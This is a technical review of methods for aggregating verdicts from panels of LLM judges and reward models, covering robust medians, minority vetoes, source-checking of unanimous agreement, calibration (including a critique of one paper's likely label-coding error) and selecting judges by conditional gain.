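With a single score per judge, the geometric median is the ordinary median. The calculation starts from the mean and repeatedly takes a new average, weighting each judge by one divided by its distance from the current estimate, so distant judges have little influence. The method works as long as fewer than half the judges break down. It can also detect unusual combinations of scores that a separate median for each quality would miss. For example, if the true ratings for two qualities are both 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, a broken judge's ratings of 0 and 5 are each possible,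 but the pair lies far from the other judges' ratings.

To test the method, Acharya and colleagues replaced up to half the verdicts of three-judge panels with artificial errors. Numbers far outside the rating scale had the largest effect. When they replaced 40% of the verdicts, the root-mean-square error was 4,951 for the mean and 9.2 for the geometric median. Both results were useless because the true ratings ran from 0 to 4, and a simple range check would have worked better.

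A more realistic test replaced 30% of the verdicts with random mixtures of the lowest and highest scores. The geometric median cut the error of a panel totaling 38 billion parameters from 1.45 to 1.18. A single judge with 675 billion parameters had an error of 1.55, but the test replaced 30% of its verdicts too, so the result doesn't show that the small panel beats a large judge that works normally.

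The most common real failure in this study was an unreadable reply, which the software recorded as zero. This happened on 0.6% of items in one dataset and 3.4% in another, where the smallest judge failed on 33%. When Acharya and colleagues simulated such zeros, the mean and the geometric median did about equally well. Treating an unreadable verdict as missing, as Li does, solves this problem more directly. On uncorrupted panels, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, so using it loses little accuracy. But it protects only when a minority of judges are broken, and if most of them share a bias, the geometric median will have it too.

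### The judge that saw the error

The scores 7, 8, 7 and 1 could also come from three judges that missed an invented quotation and one that detected it. The median is still 7. Evaluators build varied panels partly so that one judge can catch what the others miss, and a rule that discounts outliers loses this benefit.

Which explanation is more likely depends on how often the judge breaks down. Suppose 10% of answers have a serious flaw that only the fourth judge can detect. It detects 80% of these flaws, and otherwise gives a low score only when it breaks down. If it breaks down on 3.4% of answers, the average rate in the dataset with more failures, its lone low scores are justified 73% of the time. At the smallest judge's rate of 33%, they are justified only 23% of the time. The median ignores the low score in both cases.

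An evaluator can resolve part of the conflict by removing detectable breakdowns, such as unreadable replies, before combining the scores. If one judge's score still differs from the rest, the difference is then more likely to reflect a real problem with the item being judged. The weight given to that score should depend on the judge's record on labelled items.

### A veto for lenient panels

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, go further and let a minority of judges overrule the majority. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students and then judge whether each comment was valid. People had labelled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid. Most judges approved over 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones.

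Jain and colleagues used 14 judges to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid. The worst single-judge estimate was off by 17.6 percentage points, and the worst majority-vote estimate by 14.8. Much of the majority's error came from badly formatted verdicts. About 10% of verdicts were unusable, and a rule that requires eight votes for "valid" in effect treats a missing vote as "invalid". Repairing the formatting reduced the majority's worst error to 4.8 points. A minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four judges call it invalid, reduced it further to 2.8 points and did almost as well without the repairs. The threshold of four was chosen using the human labels, so it may not suit other panels.

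The veto is better at estimating a model's overall quality than at judging individual comments. It still approved 69% of the invalid comments and rejected 4.5% of the valid ones. Because 7.5% of comments were invalid, these errors amount to 5.2% and 4.2% of all comments. They nearly cancel in the estimate of overall quality, but the veto misjudges about 9% of comments, more than the 7.5% error rate from approving everything.

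If labels are available, an evaluator can correct the total directly. Let $g$ be the share of valid comments, $v^+$ the share of valid comments that a judge approves, and $v^-$ the share of invalid ones that it rejects. The judge's approval rate is then

$$a = g\,v^+ + (1-g)(1-v^-).$$

If a judge approves 96% of valid comments, 75% of invalid ones and 94.5% of all comments, then 92.9% of the comments are valid. Jain and colleagues fitted the equation behind this calculation to all the judges and models together. With human labels for five models, the estimate for the sixth was off by 1.2 percentage points on average. They call this a twofold improvement on the veto, but they are comparing an average error with the veto's largest error over six models, which was 2.8 points.

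A veto is also meant for a panel that is too lenient. On Shu's panel of seven code judges, the majority rejected 7.5% of correct programs when the vote was clear and 33.7% when it was four to three. The share of incorrect programs it accepted rose much less, from 39.1% to 53.6%. If any three judges could have vetoed a program, the panel would have rejected every correct program that it accepted by four votes to three.

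### Checking agreement against sources

Any rule that uses only the votes gives the same verdict to every item with the same votes. In Jain and colleagues' study, the 14 judges unanimously approved 26% of the invalid comments. No threshold could reject these without also rejecting the valid comments that every judge approved, which were more than half of all valid comments.

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, send such agreement to a second check when a panel's record suggests that it is unreliable. Their panel of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B first decides whether short claims are true without consulting any source. Using a labelled calibration set, Zhou and Lin measure how strongly the judges' errors correlate on false claims alone. They also calculate the lift, which is the rate $q$ at which all three judges accept a false claim, divided by the rate expected if they erred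 independently:

$$L = \frac{q}{p_1p_2p_3},$$

where $p_j$ is the share of false claims that judge $j$ accepts. They flag the panel as risky if the correlation exceeds 0.15, the lift exceeds 1.5, and a statistical test finds that chance is an unlikely explanation. For a flagged panel, every claim that the majority accepts goes back to the same judges with a trusted source. Rejected claims stay rejected.

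Zhou and Lin created false claims by altering numbers or names in true ones. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.40 on changed numbers and 0.37 on changed names. The lift was higher for names (18.1) than for numbers (3.1), but a high lift does not mean that shared errors are common. Among false claims that GPT-4o could recognise, all three judges accepted 3.1% of those with changed names, compared with 15.9% of those with changed numbers.

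The table shows the results for changed numbers, averaged over ten random splits with 300 test claims each.

| Rule | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Judge calls with a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Accept only if unanimous | 20.1% | 27.3% | 0 |
| Check claims with split votes | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| JuryProbe | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Check every claim | 0% | 100% | 900 |

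Checking only split votes leaves every unanimous mistake uncorrected. JuryProbe removed all the false acceptances with about half as many calls as checking every claim. But it also rejected 42% of the true claims, because it never rechecks rejected claims. It therefore suits cases where accepting a false claim is much worse than rejecting a true one and where sources are expensive to obtain.

The improvement comes entirely from checking claims against sources. Zhou and Lin point out that for a flagged panel, JuryProbe is equivalent to checking every accepted claim. The calibration step only determines when to skip the check. For claims that contradicted themselves, JuryProbe skipped it in all ten splits, which saved about 85 source lookups per 300 claims and raised false acceptances only from 0.9% to 1.3%. However, Zhou and Lin had constructed those claims as a control. On three sets of claims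 from existing benchmarks, the method flagged the panel in eight to ten of the ten splits, so there is little evidence yet that it can recognise a panel whose agreement is safe to trust. A decision to skip the check can also become unsafe when the claims change. When claims with changed numbers replaced all the false claims in the control, a panel that had passed its calibration test accepted 42.9% of them.

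Results also depend on the sources the judges receive. On scientific claims, a simple keyword search for evidence reduced false acceptances from 21.1% to 2.1%, but acceptance of true claims also fell, from 59.5% to 32.6%. Larger judges still needed sources. A panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims, compared with 10 for the small panel. By majority vote, it accepted 44, but only two when the judges had the abstracts of the relevant papers.

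## Adding LLM judges to panels of reward models

Evaluators with labelled items can use them to choose judges, and they usually keep the most accurate. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li argues that this discards useful information. Li advises anyone who wants reliable probabilities as well as winners to keep even the weak judges, and to learn from the labels how far to trust the panel's combined vote. The theory is sound, but the main experimental result probably comes from how Li coded the data, and most of the results that don't depend on the coding favour small panels.

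### The judges on each panel

Li started from the verdicts that the developers of four benchmarks had already collected, and added LLM judges to three of the four sets.

| Benchmark | Items | Judges supplied with the benchmark | LLM judges added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 100 reward models | 4 local | 104 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 reward models | None | 174 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 32, mostly LLM judges | 6 through APIs | 38 |
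| LLMBar | 419 | 44 LLM judges | 5 through APIs, 4 local | 53 |

Li wanted to know whether weak but varied judges help, but the two benchmarks for LLM judges had little variety. JudgeBench's judges were all between 54% and 84% accurate, and LLMBar's 44 judges came from a small number of base models under different prompts. Li therefore added six judges run through APIs (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen3 32B and three Llama models) and several run locally, which were open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from Alibaba, Google, Meta and Mistral.

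All the added judges received the same prompt, which Li modelled on MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chatbots. For JudgeBench's coding pairs, they received a separate version that showed two programs. The panel skipped any verdict that Li's parser could not read.

Li recommends reviewing any judge that gives readable verdicts on fewer than 90% of items. All six API judges in the JudgeBench panel fall below that threshold, with coverage from 47% to 88%, although Li writes that the panel passes. The format of their replies probably doesn't explain the low coverage, because five of the six gave verdicts on more than 90% of RewardBench 2 with the same kind of prompt. Li left the four local judges out of the JudgeBench panel, partly for low coverage, although three of them covered 90% or more.

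RewardBench is the only main panel that adds LLM judges to a large set of reward models, and it adds just four. Li gives no results for the 100 reward models alone, so we cannot tell from this panel what the LLM judges contributed.

### Why an extra vote cannot hurt an ideal forecaster

Imagine a forecaster who knows, for every possible pattern of votes, how often each answer turns out to be right. Now show this forecaster one more judge's vote. The forecaster can always ignore it and do as well as before, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. Li proves this for both the Brier score and the NLL. Let $Y$ be the true label, $X_S$ the votes of a small panel and $X_T$ the votes of a larger panel that includes it. For the Brier score, the proof rests on one identity:

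$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_S)] = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_T)] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_T] \mid X_S)\bigr].$$

The left side is the best possible Brier score with the small panel, and the first term on the right is the best possible score with the large one. The last term measures how much the new votes change the forecast. It is a variance, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the added judges are redundant. Li states the result for judges whose errors are independent, but the proof does not use independence, so the result also holds for panels with shared errors.

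As in the earlier panel of one strong and two weak judges, the gain from adding a judge can come entirely from better confidence estimates. A judge that is right 70% of the time gets a Brier score of 0.210 if it states 70% confidence in every verdict. If the panel adds a second, independent judge that is equally accurate, and follows the first whenever they disagree, accuracy stays at 70%. But the two agree on 58% of items, and the first judge is right on 84.5% of those and half of the rest. Stating these probabilities instead lowers the Brier score to 0.181.

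If the second judge is right only 30% of the time, the gain is the same, because the forecaster can reverse its vote. Li's other main theorem makes this symmetry general. For independent judges with known accuracies $p_k$, and two equally common labels, the error rate of the best weighted vote is at most

$$\tfrac12 \exp\Bigl(-\sum_k C_k\Bigr), \qquad C_k = -\tfrac12 \log\bigl(1-(2p_k-1)^2\bigr).$$

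The contribution $C_k$ depends only on how far a judge's accuracy is from 50%, in either direction. It is 0.020 for a judge at 60%, 0.087 at 70% or 30%, and 0.511 at 90%. By this measure, one judge at 90% contributes as much as 25 independent judges at 60%. The bound on the panel's error rate is loose. For nine judges at 70%, the bound is 22.8%, while the true error rate is 9.9%.

Reversing a judge's votes is safe only if the evaluator is sure that the judge does worse than chance, which can take many labels. For example, an evaluator needs about 400 labelled items before an accuracy of 45% is two standard errors below 50%. Li advises evaluators to remove judges whose accuracy is two standard errors below 50%, even though under the theorem those are the judges whose votes an evaluator could most safely reverse.

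A real evaluator also falls short of the ideal forecaster. The 38 judges on the JudgeBench panel can vote in about 275 billion patterns, and Li had 175 labelled items to learn what the patterns mean. Any usable rule has to simplify, and adding judges can make a simplified rule less accurate. Li's log-odds weights, for example, treat the judges as independent. If the second judge in the example copied the first, an ideal forecaster would notice and stay at 70%. Li's rule would count the same vote twice and give 84.5%, which raises the Brier score from 0.210 to 0.231.

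Learning a separate probability for each pattern of votes can work less well as judges are added, because each extra judge spreads the same labels over more patterns. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* tested a table of these probabilities on LLMBar, with 300 labelled items to fill it. Using all seven judges gave a Brier score of 0.211. Using only as many judges as did best on separate validation items, about four on average, lowered it to 0.203.

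### All judges against the best few

Li's experiments ask whether the theoretical advantage survives these difficulties. Half of each benchmark served as the labelled calibration set and the other half as the test set, over 100 random splits. Li compared the full panel with the three, five or ten judges that were most accurate on the calibration set. In each case, log-odds weighting first turned the votes into a raw probability $p$ that the label is 1. A method called beta calibration then corrected it:

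$$q(p) = \sigma\bigl(a\log p + b\log(1-p) + c\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

With $a = 1$, $b = -1$ and $c = 0$, the formula leaves $p$ unchanged. All three numbers are fitted to the labels, with a small penalty for moving far from these starting values. The table gives the NLL before and after this correction, and the accuracy before it.

| Panel | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench NLL, before → after | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench NLL, before → after | RewardBench 2 NLL, after |
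|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best three | 80.3% | 0.501 → 0.019 | 95.7% | 0.200 → 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Best five | 79.3% | 0.589 → 0.019 | 95.9% | 0.214 → 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Best ten | 78.5% | 0.801 → 0.017 | 95.8% | 0.257 → 0.007 | 0.011 |
| All judges | 73.9% | 1.224 → 0.016 | 93.6% | 0.411 → 0.006 | 0.006 |

Before calibration, the small panels do better on both measures. Keeping only the best five judges raises accuracy on JudgeBench by more than five points. The full panel's NLL there is higher than the 0.693 it would get by assigning 50% to every item. It assigns at least 90% probability to its preferred answer on 87% of the items, and it is right on 77.7% of those.

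After calibration, the order reverses. The full panel has the lowest loss on all three benchmarks in the table, and on RewardBench 2 its loss is less than half that of the best five judges. On LLMBar it also beats the best three and the best five, though the best ten do slightly better. Li then tried other ways to find a smaller panel that would beat the full one. On JudgeBench, a panel with one judge per family, counting all the reward models as one family, had a loss of 0.0185, compared with 0.0157 for all 38 judges. Removing judges one at a time could produce a panel that matched the full one, but it kept most of the judges, such as 88 of 104 on RewardBench.

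### A correction that repairs every wrong verdict

A loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench is hard to believe. It means the forecasts typically gave the right answer a probability above 98%, on pairs where the same judges' weighted vote was wrong a quarter of the time. The clearest case is in Li's accuracy results for a plain majority vote, where the calibrator's only input is the share of judges who voted for label 1. On JudgeBench, this vote was right 70.4% of the time. After beta calibration, it was right 100% of the time on test items the calibrator had not seen.

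If both labels are equally common and the order of the answers is random, no correction of a single score can do this. Suppose only 30% of the judges are right about an item. The score, which is the share of votes for label 1, is then 0.3 if the correct label is 1 and 0.7 if it is 0. If 70% of the judges are right, the two scores are swapped. A score of 0.3 can therefore come from either label, and a correction that uses only the score has to treat both cases the same way.

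Moving the cut-off away from 0.5 helps only a little. A lower cut-off could classify every item with label 1 correctly, but at most 70.4% of the items with label 0, because the majority was wrong on the others, so the average accuracy across the two labels could not exceed 85.2%.

The likely explanation is that Li's data record whether each judge was right rather than which answer it chose. A right verdict would then be stored as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and the true label would be 1 on every item. Log-odds weighting and majority vote still work normally on such data because they treat the two labels alike. But a calibrator that can favour one label will learn from the calibration set that the answer is always 1, and can then predict the test items correctly without using the judges' verdicts.

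We can only infer that every label is 1, because Li does not report how many items have each label and the paper links to no code that would settle it. Several of the paper's other results support this inference. The weighted panel forecasts the probability that a label is 1. Before calibration, its forecasts fill all fifteen bins from 0 to 1, but after calibration they all fall in the top three, above 0.8. Li reports that the calibrated forecasts are also right on every item, which is possible only if every label is 1.

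More flexible calibrators reached an NLL of 0.001 on all four benchmarks. That is the lowest possible value when probabilities are capped at 0.999, and a calibrator that always predicts label 1 would reach it. Li dismisses these results as overfitting to the training items, but the losses were measured on the test half, and overfitting makes forecasts on new items worse.

Platt scaling, a simpler method, multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. Temperature scaling only multiplies them, so Platt scaling should do about as well or better. But in Li's comparison on JudgeBench, temperature scaling reduced the full panel's loss from about 1.2 to 0.55, while Platt scaling left it at 1.23. Li suggests that Platt scaling had too few parameters, but temperature scaling has fewer. Common software for fitting Platt scaling does not run when all the labels are the same, and a program that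 then kept the old scores would produce this result. Elsewhere the paper reports a loss of 0.012 for Platt scaling on JudgeBench, so Li may have used more than one version.

The size of the calibrated losses also fits. If every label is 1 and 70% of the votes on each item are right, minimising the average loss plus Li's penalty gives an NLL of 0.017. With 60% of the votes right, the NLL is 0.022. Li reports 0.020 to 0.023 for calibrated vote shares on all four benchmarks, even though the majority vote was right on 70% of JudgeBench and 90% of RewardBench.

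The same calculation suggests why the full panel had the lower loss. If the raw score is 0.9 on every item, the calibrated loss falls to 0.007. If the raw score is 0.1 on every item, the panel is confidently wrong each time, yet the loss is only 0.013, still lower than for a panel that assigns the right answer a probability of 70%. The formula easily pushes extreme scores towards label 1, whether they start near 0 or near 1. A larger panel produces more extreme scores because log-odds weighting adds up more votes, so its loss may be lower for reasons unrelated to what the judges know.

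RewardBench 2 results fit this coding of "right" and "wrong" because a reward model either ranks the right answer first or does not. Li describes the benchmark as 1,865 pairs, although most of its prompts come with four answers, so the theorem about weak judges no longer applies in the same way. A judge that picks the right answer 30% of the time is better than chance, which is 25%, and its pick is still more likely to be right than any of the other three answers, so reversing its vote would be a mistake.

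### Checks that could not catch the problem

Li ran a control in which random labels replaced the true ones. The loss rose to between 0.70 and 0.75, about what guessing gives, and Li concludes that the calibrator cannot extract a signal from noise. But random labels are 0 about half the time, so they remove both the constant label and the judges' information, and the control does not show which produced the low loss with the true labels. A better test would keep the true labels and shuffle the votes between items. If the loss stayed near zero, the judges' information could not be the reason for it.

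Li also found a correlation of 0.94 between the rankings of the items before and after calibration, and took this as a sign that calibration had corrected the probabilities without changing the decisions. But calibration raised the weighted panel's accuracy on JudgeBench from 74% to 100%, so it must have reversed about a quarter of the panel's decisions.

A third check divided JudgeBench into three equal groups by how much the judges agreed. In the group with the least agreement, calibration reduced the loss from 3.47 to 0.038. A loss of 3.47 means that the panel typically gave the right answer a probability of about 3%. Such confident mistakes should occur mainly where most judges agree on the wrong answer. Their presence in the low-agreement group would make sense if "agreement" meant the share of judges who were right.

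The advice about how many labels to collect has the same weakness. According to Li, about 30 are enough for beta calibration, whose loss on JudgeBench was 0.567 with 20 labels and 0.018 with 30. But with 20 labels, beta calibration and temperature scaling have identical losses to three decimal places on all four benchmarks. The program seems to have used temperature scaling for very small samples and switched to beta calibration somewhere before 30 labels.

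*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, which appeared a month later, includes every pair in both orders, so that each label is right exactly half the time. After calibration, its seven judges had an NLL of 0.101 and an accuracy of 97.1% on a sample of RewardBench, and an NLL of 0.557 and an accuracy of 71.9% on LLMBar. Li's full panels had losses of 0.006 and 0.012 on the same two benchmarks. The later paper is not a replication, since it uses different judges and cites Li's conclusion without rerunning the experiment, but it gives a more realistic idea of what calibration can achieve with judges of this strength.

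### Results that do not depend on the labels

The theorem about the ideal forecaster is unaffected, as are the results for majority vote and for log-odds weighting before calibration. The results for temperature scaling are also unaffected, because it too treats both labels alike. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number learned from the labels, which suits a panel that is overconfident because its judges share errors. In the earlier example, the nine judges' unanimous verdicts are right 83.3% of the time, but log-odds weighting gives odds of 2,050 to 1. Dividing the log-odds by 4.7 reduces the odds to the correct 5 to 1.

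With temperature scaling, the full panel had an NLL of 0.545 on JudgeBench and 0.229 on RewardBench. The best three judges did better without calibration, at 0.501 and 0.200. An evaluator could do slightly better by following the best three and setting the probability that each verdict is right to their accuracy on the benchmark. Their accuracy of 80.3% on JudgeBench gives an NLL of 0.496, and 95.7% on RewardBench gives 0.177. On these two benchmarks, the small panel picks the right answer more often and gives more reliable confidence estimates. Li's paper reports two NLLs for the uncalibrated full panel on RewardBench 2, 1.454 in one table and 0.560 in another, so either panel could be ahead there.

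Removing judges probably helps because judges share errors. In Li's simulation of 30 independent judges, nearly equal in skill and 70% accurate on average, keeping them all beat the best pruning rule by 3.2 points. With real judges, log-odds weighting can let five that are 60% accurate outweigh one that is 84% accurate, and it counts a mistake five times if all five make it for the same reason.

These comparisons show that adding up every judge's log-odds is a poor way to use a large panel. The weak judges may still provide useful information, because temperature scaling shrinks the whole sum without identifying which votes repeat each other. Accuracy alone isn't a good guide to which judges to keep either, since Li and colleagues improved a panel by replacing two of its judges with less accurate ones.

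### Four LLM judges among 174 reward models

Li ran one direct test of adding LLM judges to a panel of reward models, in which the four local judges joined the 174 reward models on RewardBench 2. The calibrated loss rose slightly with log-odds weighting and fell slightly with Dawid–Skene. Li calls the panel saturated, meaning it already holds nearly all the information a new judge could bring, and attributes this to the 174 reward models coming from a small number of similar training recipes. Li also blames the new judges' missing verdicts, 5–8% of the total, which log-odds weighting handles less well than Dawid–Skene.

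The reward models in Li's panel may have been trained in similar ways. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models for their study of the benchmark, using a few base models and two collections of preference data. Many differed only in settings such as the learning rate or the number of passes through the data, and some were trained on deliberately reversed preferences to test robustness to bad labels. If these models make up much of Li's panel, many of its votes will be near copies of one another.

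The calibrated loss is not evidence that the judges are redundant, though. If every label is 1, the loss will be close to its minimum whether or not they are redundant, so a new judge can hardly lower it. Li also fitted a statistical model that attributes 96.4% of the variation in the verdicts to differences between judges and the rest to the difficulty of the items. This is evidence against the idea that hard items stop the panel from improving. But it doesn't establish redundancy either, because judges can differ widely in overall accuracy whether or not they fail on the same items. Error correlations between the reward models could show redundancy, as could comparing the panel's accuracy with and without the new judges.

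The four local judges were also a weak test of what LLM judges can add. Li had RewardBench 2 verdicts from the six API judges too, but excluded them to avoid complicating the analysis of saturation with a different kind of judge. The API judges' accuracy ranged from 69% to 87% on the items they covered, and Li describes them as about as accurate as the median reward model or better. The best, Qwen3 32B, scored higher than the 84.2% Li reports for all 174 reward models combined. This comparison may favor Qwen3 32B, because the prompt for LLM judges shows only two answers, while the reward models may have had the harder task of ranking the right answer above three wrong ones.

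## Choosing judges by what they add to the panel

An evaluator can measure what a new judge adds by fitting the panel's forecasts to labelled items with and without the judge's votes, then comparing the two on held-out labelled items. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) builds whole panels this way, adding one judge at a time until the next is no longer worth its price. The method accepts any kind of judge, including native reward models, safety classifiers, and verifiers (programs that check an answer, for example by running tests). But the tested pools contain only LLM judges and verifiers, so the results don't show what a reward model would add.

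### Gain, given the judges already chosen

Let $Y$ be the true label and $\eta_S$ the best possible forecast of it from the votes of a panel $S$. The conditional gain of a new judge $j$ is the fall in expected squared error when its vote joins the others:

$$g(j \mid S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-\eta_S)^2\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-\eta_{S\cup\{j\}})^2\bigr].$$

For a yes-or-no label, this is how much the best achievable Brier score falls. It can't be negative, for the same reason that an extra vote can't hurt Li's ideal forecaster.

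How much a judge improves a panel's forecasts depends heavily on which judges are already on the panel. With no judges and two equally common labels, the best forecast is 50% and the Brier score is 0.25. Adding a judge with accuracy $p$ lowers the score by $(p-\tfrac12)^2$, to $p(1-p)$. A judge that is right 60% of the time therefore lowers it by 0.010 on its own, but by only 0.0013 if the panel already has an independent judge that is right 90% of the time.

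Zhu and colleagues assign roles to judges by comparing this gain with a threshold, usually 0.005. A complement's gain meets the threshold over all items, so the panel uses it on every item. A specialist's gain meets the threshold within a slice, meaning a group of items such as one category of a benchmark, and the panel uses it only on that slice. A judge can be both. If a judge's gain doesn't meet the threshold overall or in any slice, it is a copy, and the panel drops it. The term "copy" is a little misleading, because the 60% judge in the example counts as a copy of the 90% judge even though their errors are unrelated.

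### Adding one judge at a time

The selection loop needs labelled items on which every candidate judge has already voted. On LLMBar, Zhu and colleagues used 209 rows to fit forecasts, another 209 to choose judges, and 419 for the final test. Each row is one pair of answers presented in one order.

The loop usually starts from an empty panel. For each candidate, it fits a table that gives the average label of the items with each pattern of votes. A pattern that never occurred during fitting gets the overall average. The loop then measures how much the candidate lowers squared error on the second set of rows and can subtract a penalty for its price. The candidate with the largest net gain joins if that gain exceeds the threshold. When no candidate qualifies, the common panel is complete, and the loop runs again within each slice to look for specialists. Finally, the evaluator refits the tables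 on both sets and tests the finished panel once.

An evaluator must know which slice an item belongs to before the specialist judge votes on it. The evaluator can route items by their source or by another judge's verdict, but not by the human label that the panel is meant to predict.

With only 209 rows, a gain as small as the 0.005 threshold can't be measured reliably. In the earlier example of two independent judges that are each right 70% of the time, adding the second has a true gain of 0.029, but an estimate from 209 independent items would have a standard error of about 0.011, twice the threshold. Many of the later additions therefore depend on chance. When Zhu and colleagues halved the labelled data for LLMBar, the panel's error barely changed, but the new and old plans shared only about a quarter of their calls. They advise evaluators to repeat the selection on several random splits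 and keep the calls that recur.

Adding judges one at a time can also miss two that are useful only together. Suppose the right answer is "yes" exactly when two judges disagree. Neither vote alone helps predict the answer, so the loop would add neither judge. Zhu and colleagues checked for such pairs after the loop had stopped. They found none in ten splits of LLMBar. In three of ten splits of JailbreakBench, a set of responses to harmful requests, at least one pair cleared the threshold when no single judge did.

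### Results in eight settings

The pools had five to seven judges. Most were open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the strongest was usually DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much larger model called through an API. The table gives the mean squared error on test items, averaged over ten splits. "Learned weights" means a weighted sum of all the judges' votes, with weights fitted to the labels.

| What the judges assess | Best single judge | All judges, table of patterns | Selected panel (calls per item) | All judges, learned weights |
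|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in maths solutions (GSM8K) | 0.235 | 0.211 | 0.214 (2.9) | 0.196 |
| Programs that may fail hidden tests (MBPP) | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.010 (1.7) | 0.007 |
| Safety of responses (JailbreakBench) | 0.118 | 0.129 | 0.109 (2.3) | 0.107 |
| Instruction following (LLMBar) | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.188 (3.5) | 0.180 |
| Preferences (RewardBench) | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.029 (1.8) | 0.020 |
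| Users' preferences (Arena100K) | 0.232 | 0.246 | 0.232 (1.0) | 0.229 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 0.0450 | 0.0601 | 0.0450 (1.0) | 0.0446 |
| Answers to hard maths problems (MATH-500) | 0.073 | 0.054 | 0.068 (1.7) | 0.054 |

On Arena100K and SummEval, the loop stopped after choosing one judge, and the table of all seven did worse than that judge alone. On MATH-500, the full panel had clearly lower error than the panel the loop selected. The loop did best on LLMBar, where its panel was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the best single judge and 66.9% for the table of all seven. The seven-judge table had a slightly better Brier score than the best single judge, even though it picked the right answer less often.

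Zhu and colleagues present LLMBar as their clearest case for specialists, but one of their own checks suggests otherwise. When they raised the threshold to 0.020, the panel averaged 2.00 calls per item instead of 3.46, and accuracy rose to 74.4%. Specialists vote on only some items, so an average of exactly two calls probably means that the panel was a fixed pair with no specialists. The pair was probably DeepSeek and Prometheus, which had already been chosen for the common panel in all ten splits. The gain is within the variation between splits, so the specialists may not have hurt accuracy, but there is no evidence that they improved it.

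Routing by LLMBar's categories would also be hard to do outside the benchmark, because the categories record how its developers constructed each misleading answer, and ordinary answers have no such label.

On JailbreakBench, routing seems to have helped more. The common panel alone had an error of 0.120, and adding specialists lowered it to 0.109. But the panel chose which specialist to call using a GPT-4 safety verdict that came with the dataset. This verdict is in effect an eighth judge that the seven-judge panels didn't have, and it isn't counted in the 2.3 calls. Each specialist appeared in fewer than half the splits.

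The programming result also needs a different explanation from the paper's, which describes a cheap verifier with a few LLM judges added. The panel included a verifier in only two of ten splits, while Prometheus and DeepSeek each appeared in seven. The verifier count follows from the averages of 1.70 calls and a cost of 1.52, since a verifier costs 0.1 of an LLM call. In the setting that tests mathematical reasoning, calls and cost were both 2.90, so the panel never used the verifier, which checks only final answers, while the judges had to assess the steps. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, where unit tests settled the question, the loop selected the verifier and stopped.

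Conditional gain did not consistently beat simpler ways of choosing judges. Zhu and colleagues compared it with picking about the same number of judges by accuracy, by low correlation, or by a mix of the two. The best of these rules had slightly lower error than conditional gain in three settings and the same error in two. Conditional gain did better on MBPP, JailbreakBench and LLMBar, though on the last two it also had the benefit of knowing the slice.

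Its advantage is clearest when the pool contains duplicate judges. Zhu and colleagues added four exact copies of the DeepSeek judge to the LLMBar pool, and the selected panel did not change. A Dawid–Skene-style method counted the copies as separate evidence, and its error rose from 0.206 to 0.286, which is worse than the 0.25 from assigning every item a probability of 50%.

Giving the same judge a reworded prompt is a milder form of duplication. With two prompts for each of five judges, the table of all ten was right on 56.7% of LLMBar items, below the best single judge's 61.3%. The selected panel reached 71.4% with 3.6 calls. Learned weights over all ten reached 68.6% but gave better probabilities, with an error of 0.203 compared with the selected panel's 0.212.

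### Learned weights over every judge

Learned weights had lower error than the best single judge in all eight settings. The technique, called stacking, treats the judges' votes as inputs to a small statistical model. In the logistic version, the forecast is

$$\hat p = \sigma\Bigl(b + \sum_j w_j x_j\Bigr),$$

where $x_j$ is 1 if judge $j$ votes for the first answer, 0 if it votes for the second and ½ for a tie. Unlike log-odds weighting, stacking fits all the weights together, so two judges that make the same mistakes can share the weight that one of them would get alone.

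Compared with the best judge, stacking cut error by 70% on MBPP and 35% on RewardBench, but by only 1.5% on Arena100K and less than 1% on SummEval. Zhu and colleagues tried several versions of stacking and chose among them using separate validation items. Choosing whichever version did best on the test items would have exaggerated the gains, which matters when some of them are this small.

The companion paper, *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, shows how much the results would have been overstated. It uses the same seven judges on four of the datasets, with 300 to 800 labels for fitting, and reports the error of each method and of the method that would have been selected using validation items.

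| | RewardBench | LLMBar | SummEval | Arena100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.032 | 0.219 | 0.045 | 0.234 |
| All seven, table of patterns | 0.028 | 0.211 | 0.059 | 0.245 |
| All seven, equal weights, then calibrated | 0.022 | 0.245 | 0.047 | 0.231 |
| Weighting method with the lowest test error | 0.021 | 0.181 | 0.043 | 0.228 |
| Weighting method chosen on validation items | 0.023 | 0.183 | 0.044 | 0.232 |

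Choosing the winner after the test would have improved the result by 0.001 to 0.004. On Arena100K, choosing it beforehand removes most of the apparent gain over a single judge, which shrinks from 0.006 to 0.002. The winner chosen beforehand still beats the best judge on all four datasets, but only its leads on RewardBench and LLMBar are large compared with the standard errors of 0.001 to 0.004. This is a check on the method rather than a replication, because the two papers share many verdicts.

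Weighting the judges equally worked well on RewardBench and Arena100K. On LLMBar, it was hardly better than always predicting 50%, while stacking gave the largest gain over a single judge. When some judges are much better than others, the evaluator needs labels to learn how much weight to give each one.

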